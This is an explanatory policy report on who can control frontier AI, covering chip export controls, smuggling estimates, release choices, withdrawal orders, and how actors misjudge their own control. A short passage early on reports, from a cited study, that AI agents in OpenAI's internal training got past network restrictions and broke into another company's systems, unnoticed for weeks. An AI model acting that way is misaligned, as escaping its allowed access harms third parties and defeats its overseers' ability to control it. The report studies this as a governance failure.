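# Who can still control frontier AI: the levers open to regulators, labs and states, and how they misjudge them

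## The levers, who holds them, and what it means to have control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. A few companies, called labs, train these models, and nearly all of these labs are in the United States or China. Governments and labs have a limited set of levers, or actions that can change how people build, release or use frontier AI. They can restrict chip sales or the rental of computing power, slow development, test a model before release, choose how to release it, order its withdrawal, make public pledges and pass laws.

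Two US measures show how differently these levers can work. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and by 12:25 the next morning Fortune had reported that the company had disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026). The United States has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s.

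### From chip to user

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, which a lab may own or rent from a cloud provider. Governments have two levers at this point, before the model exists. They can require an export licence, which is permission to send a controlled item or technology to a foreign country or person, for sales of chips or the machines that make them. They can also try to restrict remote access, which means renting chips in a distant data centre over the internet. Rules on remote access are much looser than those on exports. Epoch AI notes that current US controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips located outside China if they pass end-use and sanctions checks.

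The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training that follow once a lab has its chips. Staff first gather and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less compute and a lot of human labour. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. A lab can slow down or pause at any of these stages, but a shortage of chips hurts most in pre-training.

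Labs can use a new model themselves before outsiders get it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company handing a growing share of its AI development to its own models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer) got past network restrictions in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations and broke into parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that regulators are watching the terms of public release, while this failure happened during internal training and evaluations.

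Pre-release testing, or pre-deployment testing, examines a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before outside users get access. Labs test their own models and also let in private testers and two government bodies: CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department (renamed CAISSI by October 2026), and the UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. Anthropic reports that before Fable 5 launched, the US government, UK AISI, outside organisations and its own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. The order to suspend access still came soon after the launch.

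The next stage is release, when a lab can either keep the weights and sell access through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model), or publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. That choice determines which levers remain. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because it controlled access to the model. Once people have downloaded the weights of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, nobody can switch it off in the same way.

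A model's abilities also grow after release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe "non-model gains", improvements that users obtain by letting a model compute for longer on each problem, connecting it to tools, or giving it data that the lab never had. In one of their examples, a new way of using computing time let a small open-weight model match larger reasoning models. Tests before release cannot cover techniques that users invent later, so some of the work has to continue after release as monitoring.

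Pledges and laws have no fixed place on this path. A lab can promise something, or a legislature can require it, at any stage.

### Who holds the levers

Labs have the most direct control because they hold the weights and decide what to train and when to release it. But they depend on chip firms and cloud providers. Nvidia, an American company, leads the chip market. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that its Chinese rival Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta also train models, so they are both labs and major owners of compute.

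About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI. That gives the US government authority over most of the hardware as well as the American labs. China has levers too. It restricted imports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier US export rules, after the US government lifted its own restrictions on the chip. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could also restrict its own labs' future models, which would expose countries that treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American pressure.

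The European Union and the US states exert influence mainly through law. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act includes monitoring of models after release. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists these laws among the measures his company supported and explains why he now thinks transparency is not enough. Countries without frontier labs, which Woodward and Rogoyski call "dependent states", are in a weaker position. They can control how models run on their own soil, and with what data, but most cannot keep up with training costs that grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year.

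| Lever | Who can pull it alone | Who needs others |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the sale of chips | The US government, for chips under its export rules; the Chinese government, for imports into China; a chip firm, for its own customers | The US government needs allied states, or buyers may find chips and chipmaking equipment elsewhere |
| Restrict rented computing power | A cloud provider, for its own customers | Governments need cloud providers to tell them who is renting |
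| Slow or pause development | A lab, for its own models | A lab that wants the whole field to slow needs its rivals and, for some agreements, its government; a worldwide slowdown needs both the US and China |
| Test before release | A lab, on its own models | CAISI, UK AISI and private testers need access from the lab, or a law that compels it |
| Choose how to release | A lab, until it publishes the weights | The US executive needs Congress for a standing power to block releases |
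| Order a model withdrawn | The US and Chinese governments, for closed models from their own labs | Other countries can block a model at home but need its home government to withdraw it elsewhere; nobody can recall downloaded weights |
| Make pledges | A lab, about its own conduct | A pledge that depends on rivals needs their signatures, and outsiders to check it |
| Pass binding laws | The US, China, the EU, US states and other countries, each on its own territory | Any of them that wants one rule for all labs needs the rest |

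Labs can act alone in four of the eight rows, but only over their own models and conduct. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that frontier AI has no single centre of control. In their account, companies build the systems and make the decisions, independent evaluators can examine and warn but cannot stop anything, and governments regulate only within their borders.

The attempt to slow development in the autumn of 2026 ran into this problem. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Amodei's plan. First, a lab would give outside evaluators the access of an employee, which it can do by itself. Second, labs in democratic countries would adopt common safety standards and limits, though some forms of that coordination would need government support. Third, governments, including authoritarian ones, would reach an agreement. The heads of several rival labs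 backed the idea. President Trump and Chinese state media rejected a slowdown, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter by the commentator Alberto.

### Four tests of control

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt it while stepping in can still change the outcome. They also include accountability for failing to use that capacity. The ability to warn or to publish a critical audit is not control. A narrower definition is enough for comparing levers. A lever is within an actor's reach if the actor has the authority and practical means to pull it in time, and pulling it has a real effect on the outcome.

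Authority means legal power or ownership. In June, the Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it now needs an export licence, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The legal basis for this was open to argument. Woodward and Rogoyski note that foreigners' use of American software over the internet had generally not counted as an export until then.

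A government that wants a narrow restriction may find that only a broad one is practical. Anthropic, for example, could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it could comply only by shutting everyone out.

The speed of a response depends as much on noticing the problem as on acting. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July, even though the company owned the models and the computers they ran on.

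Effect is the hardest of the four to judge, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened anyway. Leakage, the share of the restricted thing that gets through in breach of the rule, can weaken the effect, as when chips are smuggled. So can substitution, when people lawfully get an equivalent another way, such as through a rival's model or domestically made chips. Some effects are temporary, and these are measured by how long using the lever delays an outcome.

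The June order may have passed three tests but failed this one. The Commerce Department had a legal instrument, Anthropic could shut off access, and the shutdown took hours. But Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a technique for getting Fable 5 to find flaws in software, and the company says that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. If so, anyone who wanted that ability could simply switch to another supplier. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, and the letter gave no details to check it against. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, as Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported.

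The facts are less open to dispute when a lab makes a decision about its own training. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. He had the authority, the means and the time. Yet he estimates, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If rivals carry on, the delay may hardly change when somebody builds a model that capable, though it could still make Anthropic's own model safer. Because these are different outcomes, the fourth test can't be applied until the actor says which one it wants.

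Leaks alone do not show whether a control has worked. Chip controls may have had a large effect despite smuggling, since China still has a small fraction of the United States' compute, though heavy spending by American firms probably explains part of that gap. By contrast, Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States had largely dismantled its 1990s controls on exporting strong encryption by 2000, after the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software.

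None of the four tests covers whether the holder of a lever is willing to use it. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that it never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### The main positions

People who work on frontier AI policy disagree about which levers are worth the effort, and much of the disagreement concerns the fourth test. Supporters of compute controls regard chips as the durable lever because compute is, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts it, detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that a model's abilities and training data are not. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, much as aviation regulators can with aircraft. Others in the industry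 think companies can police themselves through good engineering and independent evaluators. Karpf opposes this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) because the companies are racing for market share and investors' money. Still others believe dangerous abilities will spread whatever anyone does, so society should prepare for them. Goemans and colleagues also recommend such preparation, but alongside other controls. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues for rules that slow development, starting with domestic regulation and then widening it into an international agreement.

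## How to estimate what a lever changes, and why estimates go wrong

Any estimate of a lever's effect is rough, because nobody can observe the same situation both with and without it. Breaking the estimate into steps at least shows which guesses it depends on.

### The steps

1. Name the outcome precisely enough to put a date on it. "Safer AI" won't do. "The first day on which any paying customer can use a model that finds serious software flaws unaided" will.
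2. Say what would happen without the lever. A lab that withholds a model for two months, when it needed those months for testing anyway, has changed nothing yet.
3. List the other routes to the same outcome, such as a rival's model, an open-weight model, an older model with better tools, or a different chip.
4. Estimate when each route opens, using a range or a set of probabilities.
5. Subtract leakage.
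6. Count the costs and the response of others. A rival that speeds up or slows down changes the dates in step 4, so the estimate may need a second pass.

Some levers change a quantity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an export rule blocks the sale of 100,000 chips to a country. Smugglers bring in 20,000, and domestic factories respond by making extra chips equivalent to another 30,000. The country then has the equivalent of 50,000 fewer chips than it would have had without the rule, which is half the number the rule blocked.

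Other levers delay an outcome. The delay runs from the date the outcome would have arrived without the lever to the date the earliest remaining route to it opens. If another route is already open, the delay is zero. By Anthropic's account, this was true of the June order. Even if the company was wrong, the order delayed the outcome by only the 18 days until access returned, unless somebody used those days to fix the safeguards.

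### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. A lab has finished a model with a dangerous ability and would otherwise release it today. It withholds the model instead. With probability 0.5, a rival releases an equally capable model in 4 months. Otherwise, an open-weight model reaches the same level in 9 months. The expected time bought is

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5 months.

The 6.5-month average can mislead planners because the delay will be either 4 months or 9. If hospitals need 6 months to repair their software before the ability spreads, they have an even chance of finishing in time.

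If there is also a 10% chance that a thief publishes the model's weights after one month, the expected time bought falls from 6.5 months to just under 6 months (0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 1).

A subtler mistake is to average each route separately and then pick the earliest average. Suppose two independent routes are each equally likely to open in month 2 or month 10. Each opens in month 6 on average, but there is a three-in-four chance that at least one opens in month 2, so the earliest opening comes in month 4 on average. The mistake makes the lever look more effective than it is, and the error grows with the number of routes.

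So far we have assumed a fixed 50% chance that the rival releases at 4 months, but the rival may react to what the first lab does. If that probability is *p* instead, the expected time bought, ignoring theft, is 9 − 5*p* months.

| The rival's response | Probability of release at 4 months | Expected time bought |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up to win the first lab's customers | 0.9 | 4.5 months |
| Carries on as before | 0.5 | 6.5 months |
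| Becomes more cautious | 0.2 | 8 months |
| Holds back as well | 0 | 9 months |

The rival is in the same position. If the first lab releases its model today, the rival gains no time by holding back. Each lab's restraint achieves more when the other also holds back, so both labs can correctly conclude that holding back alone achieves little.

### What a month is worth

Whether 6.5 months is a long time depends on how fast models are improving. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon, described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long a task takes people. The 50% time horizon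 is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. This length measures the task's difficulty, and a model usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time of this horizon at about 3.6 months. Over 6.5 months, the frontier horizon therefore grows by a factor of 2^(6.5/3.6), or about 3.5. If the withheld model could complete ten-hour tasks half the time, the best models would by then complete 35-hour tasks at the same rate. The factor is about 2.2 if the rival releases after 4 months and 5.7 if it releases after 9.

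METR (2026) had found a longer doubling time, about 7 months, for 2019 to 2025, and at that rate 6.5 months would bring less than a doubling. Faster progress also shrinks leads. A lab whose model handles tasks twice as long as its nearest rival's is 7 months ahead at the old pace but only 3.6 months ahead at the new one, if the rival improves just as quickly. An estimate of the time gained is probably too high if it relies on an old figure for a lab's lead.

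The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the factor in the example between 3.1 and 4.0. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias that might matter more. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time itself could be off.

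A bigger doubt is whether progress on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work, which is rarely as self-contained or as easy to score. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart far overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly support this. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, whereas Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. But OpenAI's agents also succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months. Agents therefore handle much shorter tasks in real work than on METR's tests, but they are improving fast enough that what models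 can do changes a lot during a six-month delay.

### How well people judge their own control

The person who estimates a lever's effect is often the person who controls it. *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) argued that people misjudge their own control when a game of chance resembles a game of skill. Langer defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant".

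In her best-known study, some people chose a lottery ticket and others received one at random. When the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back, the choosers asked for $8.67 and the others for $1.96 (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024, *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*). Clark and Wohl (2021) describe another study, in which she varied how involved people were with their ticket by having some deal with it over successive days and others all at once. She then offered to exchange it for a ticket in a lottery with obviously better odds. In the more involved group, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% in the other.

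The finding about choice has not held up well. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first, people either picked three numbers from 1 to 6 or received three at random, then rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. The pickers averaged 5.49 and the others 5.45. Langer's tickets showed different football players, and Klusowski and colleagues suggest that people who chose their ticket may have liked it more, or dreaded selling one that went on to win. Monson and colleagues repeated the last of the 17 experiments with 3,064 people, who gave the odds that each of three boxes held a prize. About 22% gave unequal odds, both among those who had chosen a box and among those who had not. Filippin and Crosetto, in *Click'n'Roll*, also found no illusion of control in a task with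 real incentives.

These experiments tested choice, so they do little to challenge Langer's result on involvement. Involvement is closer to the situation of an official who has spent three years on an export rule.

Officials and labs also differ from lottery players in having some real control. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, tested how well people judge the amount of control they have. As Collins describes the experiment in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and the click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. Participants tended to overestimate their control at 0% and 15%, and underestimated it at 85%. They judged correctly only when every click worked.

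Imperfect information could produce both errors, even in people who aren't vain. Someone who can't tell how often the click works will guess somewhere in the middle, which is too high when the true figure is near zero and too low when it is 85%. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy offer a more general theory of this kind to explain why people overestimate themselves in some situations and underestimate themselves in others.

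The 2011 paper calls for some caution, because Gino handled all of its data and journals have retracted other papers of hers over doubts about the data. Moore writes on Many Co-Authors, a site where her collaborators report who handled the data in their joint papers, that he never had the raw data. He also reports that a direct replication of the second of the three studies largely reproduced the original result. That makes the pattern credible, but the evidence for it is weaker than three studies would suggest.

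It is unclear how far these findings apply to governments and companies. A participant who clicks a mouse sees the result at once and can try again, while a government that restricts chips sees one result, years later, mixed up with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. If poor information causes the errors, officials should make larger ones. They also have motives that the participants lacked, since a minister who announced a rule wants it to have worked and a company facing regulation may prefer to look helpless. But they have analysts and critics to correct them. There is little direct evidence. The Decision Lab's *Why do we think we have more control over the world than we do?* cites a study of 185 Brazilian executives in which those in charge often overestimated their control, but this is weak evidence about governments. The experiments give a reason to check for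 errors in both directions, but they can't be used to estimate how large those errors are.

### When a chokepoint gives power, and when using it wears it down

An actor can also overestimate its control because it had that control a few years earlier. This is the usual worry about chokepoints, the places in a supply chain or network that everyone has to pass through. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard account of how states exploit them. Networks of trade, finance and data tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions capable of using that authority, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off (the "chokepoint effect").

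One of their main cases is SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions. The US Treasury used SWIFT data to trace terrorist money after September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under American and European pressure. The supply chain for advanced chips has a similar structure, although it depends on firms in Taiwan and the Netherlands as well as on Nvidia.

Cutting off a buyer gives that buyer, and others watching, a reason to pay for an alternative. In 2010, China produced more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. That year, shipments to Japan stopped during a territorial dispute. Prices rose sharply, mining companies expanded in Australia and the United States, and manufacturers found ways to use less. Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes argue in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* (2021) that adjustments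 like these limited what China could gain.

But the erosion did not last. Prices fell again, and the American mining company Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. When China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025, some foreign carmakers had to halt production. Countries that want an alternative may also fail to build one. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel called INSTEX so that companies could trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed a single transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

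A chokepoint therefore gives the most power when a replacement takes years to build and ordinary buyers won't fund one. That power fades fastest when the target expects further cut-offs and its government will support domestic suppliers even after prices drop. China's restrictions on H20 imports suggest that its government is willing to do this.

The procedure can account for this by letting the date when a substitute arrives depend on whether the lever is used. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country would need 12 years to make equivalent chips if it could buy them freely, but only 8 if it could not. A ban that starts now can keep the country short of chips for up to 8 years, but the supplier loses the last 4 years in which it could have threatened to cut off sales. Someone who expects the decisive developments in AI within five years will think the ban is worth that loss, while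 someone who expects them in ten will want to keep the threat in reserve.

### A checklist of errors

1. Taking authority for effect. A lawful order passes only one of the four tests of control. Ask what the people it affects will do the next morning.
2. Ignoring substitution. A missing route can only make a lever look stronger, so someone with no stake in the lever should read the list in step 3.
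3. Judging by rules issued. Refused licences and new regulations measure how busy a government is. Count chips in data centres, or days without access to a model.
4. Treating a rival's conduct as fixed. In the worked example, the rival's response alone moved the answer from 4.5 months to 9.
5. Claiming powerlessness when that is convenient. "If we don't build it, someone else will" is a claim about substitution, and whoever makes it should be able to name the someone and give a date.

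## Restricting the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment

Researchers have published more numbers on the US chip controls against China than on any other lever. The controls limit who can buy advanced chips and the machines that make them.

### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, first looks at a chip's specifications, mainly its total processing performance. This is the number of trillions of operations the chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. A chip above the threshold needs an export licence if the buyer is in China, or is headquartered there and wants the chip for a data centre elsewhere.

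When the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews a license application under a "presumption of denial", officials start from refusal, so sellers have little reason to apply. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved US exports of the H200 and similar chips to China from this policy to case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each application. The change covers chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller must certify that American customers won't have to wait for their own orders, and that shipments to China won't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits.

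Once BIS adds an organisation to the Entity List, suppliers need a licence to sell it goods that others can buy without one. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, and in November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for smuggling. Because the list identifies organisations by name, a smuggler can get around it by registering a new company.

China could respond to a chip ban by making its own chips, and equipment controls are meant to prevent that. Factories print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines. The most advanced of these use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Japanese firms supply other essential tools, so the United States needs the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, notes that all three countries have tightened their rules on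 selling such equipment to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, therefore has to use older machines and print fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI expects Chinese versions of the advanced machines only after 2030.

### Chips built to fit the rule

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its arithmetic performance and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia avoided the rule by making the A800 and H800, versions of its existing chips with slower connections but the same arithmetic performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in one year, and describes both as barely worse than the originals.

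In October 2023 BIS dropped its test of connection speed, so a chip's arithmetic power alone could bring it under the rule. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but very fast memory. Training a model depends mostly on arithmetic, whereas running one depends heavily on how quickly memory can supply the model's weights. By ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese firms bought almost 1.5 million H20s. Their combined arithmetic power equals that of only about 224,000 Nvidia H100s, but that comparison leaves out memory speed, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running models.

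Any fixed threshold invites this sort of engineering. A limit aimed at training can let through chips that are excellent for serving millions of users. In a letter quoted in RCR Wireless' *Nvidia warns Chinese clients of limited H20 chip supply* (2025), John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, urged officials to compare the H20 with what Chinese firms could buy at home in quantity, rather than with chips on sale in America. This is the better benchmark if the aim is to slow China down, because it accounts for whether Chinese firms could replace the H20 with domestic chips. But officials would have to revise the threshold whenever Chinese factories improve.

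The Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then announced in July that sales could resume. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). The licence requirement had made smuggling more profitable, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July.

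In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, with a 25% fee for the government. The January rule set out the conditions. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the thinking as managed access, which means selling China a chip one generation old while keeping back the newest ones, to weaken the incentive for Chinese firms to build their own.

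### The buyer's lever

According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, sellers sought permission to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. About 31% of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. The approved chips would have provided roughly as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But none had shipped as of May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

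The main obstacle to selling Nvidia's chips in China was the Chinese government. It had already blocked the H20 from about August 2025, leaving 700,000 of them idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. In January 2026, the week Washington formally approved the H200, Chinese officials told customs agents to keep it out and told technology firms not to buy it unless necessary. Those firms had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, according to The Business Times' *China's customs agents are told Nvidia's H200 chips not permitted*.

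Beijing loosened its limits on H200 imports slightly in the summer. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) described a system in which firms would apply for a specific number of chips and explain why they needed them. The total might stay below 200,000. The first deliveries followed in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, while several large internet firms had received only about 10,000 each.

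CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter, before halting shipments in November. At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips, far fewer than the reported stockpile. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or one of the figures may be wrong. Either way, far fewer chips reached the mainland than Washington had approved.

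A chip sale to China needs the consent of both the American and Chinese governments. Much of the American argument over the H200 rested on the assumption that China would let its companies buy the chip. Chris McGuire, a former US official, assumed this when he warned in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million exports in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Supporters of the sales made the same assumption when they expected them to keep Chinese firms dependent on Nvidia.

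Beijing may have been bargaining. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group, quoted in Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips*, thought it was testing what larger concessions it could get. McGuire had called the earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. But almost a year after Beijing was offered a better chip, it was still holding back most of the supply, so protecting Chinese chipmakers now looks like at least as strong a motive. The policy is expensive. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier.

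Companies are still looking for chips that satisfy both governments. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, together listed at over $35 billion.

### How many chips smugglers brought in

Smugglers usually work through a company in a third country that buys servers lawfully and sends them on, often through several brokers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, has traced current routes through Southeast Asia and university purchases.

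Every chip smuggled into China has to leave the lawful supply chain and reach a user there. Epoch AI therefore made two estimates of the total, one based on chips leaving the supply chain and the other on chips reaching users in China. Both used simulations that draw thousands of random values for each uncertain number.

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts with allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, mostly from two cases. US prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Another 111,000 come from the gap between the chips Megaspeed imported and those Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI reduces the 282,000 total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scales the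 result up to account for undetected smuggling.

The estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about 25% of diversion, so it counts each chip in a proven case as about four. Its range for the rate is 10% to 80% (60% is the upper end in a footnote), which means each known chip could count as anywhere from ten to just over one. Epoch AI bases the central figure on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where catching an offender often exposes years of earlier offences. The analogy is reasonable, but the figure is still a guess because chip diversion is a different crime. The diversion method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

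The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI draws on journalists' counts to assume between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024 and between 20 and 200 for 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allows for much larger sellers during the months of the H20 restriction, when one dealer reportedly sold $400 million of chips. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and raises the total to include the rest. The median estimate is about 700,000.

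Epoch AI then combines the two, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

There are two earlier estimates. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended their work to 2025.

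| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips through 2025 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

*Medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.*

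The newer estimates are closer on the number of chips than on computing power, because Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in more of the powerful Blackwell chips. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI built its resale model on the CNAS method. A single case can also change an estimate a lot. News of the Supermicro charges raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

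Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the Supermicro price per unit of computing power, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those servers may already be in the diversion database, but Malaysia is only one route, so the gap makes the bottom of the range look unlikely.

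### What the controls hold back

Even with leakage on this scale, the controls still matter because China can't yet make up the rest at home. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output in 2026 at 1.5 million chips and Nvidia's at 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. According to Feith, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours controls, puts Huawei's output at 1% to 2% of total US production.

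The shortage that limits Huawei most at present is in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI reached its figure of 1.5 million by asking where the memory for each chip would come from:

- 750,000 chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity.
- 430,000 use old stocks of Korean memory and memory smuggled in 2025.
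- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
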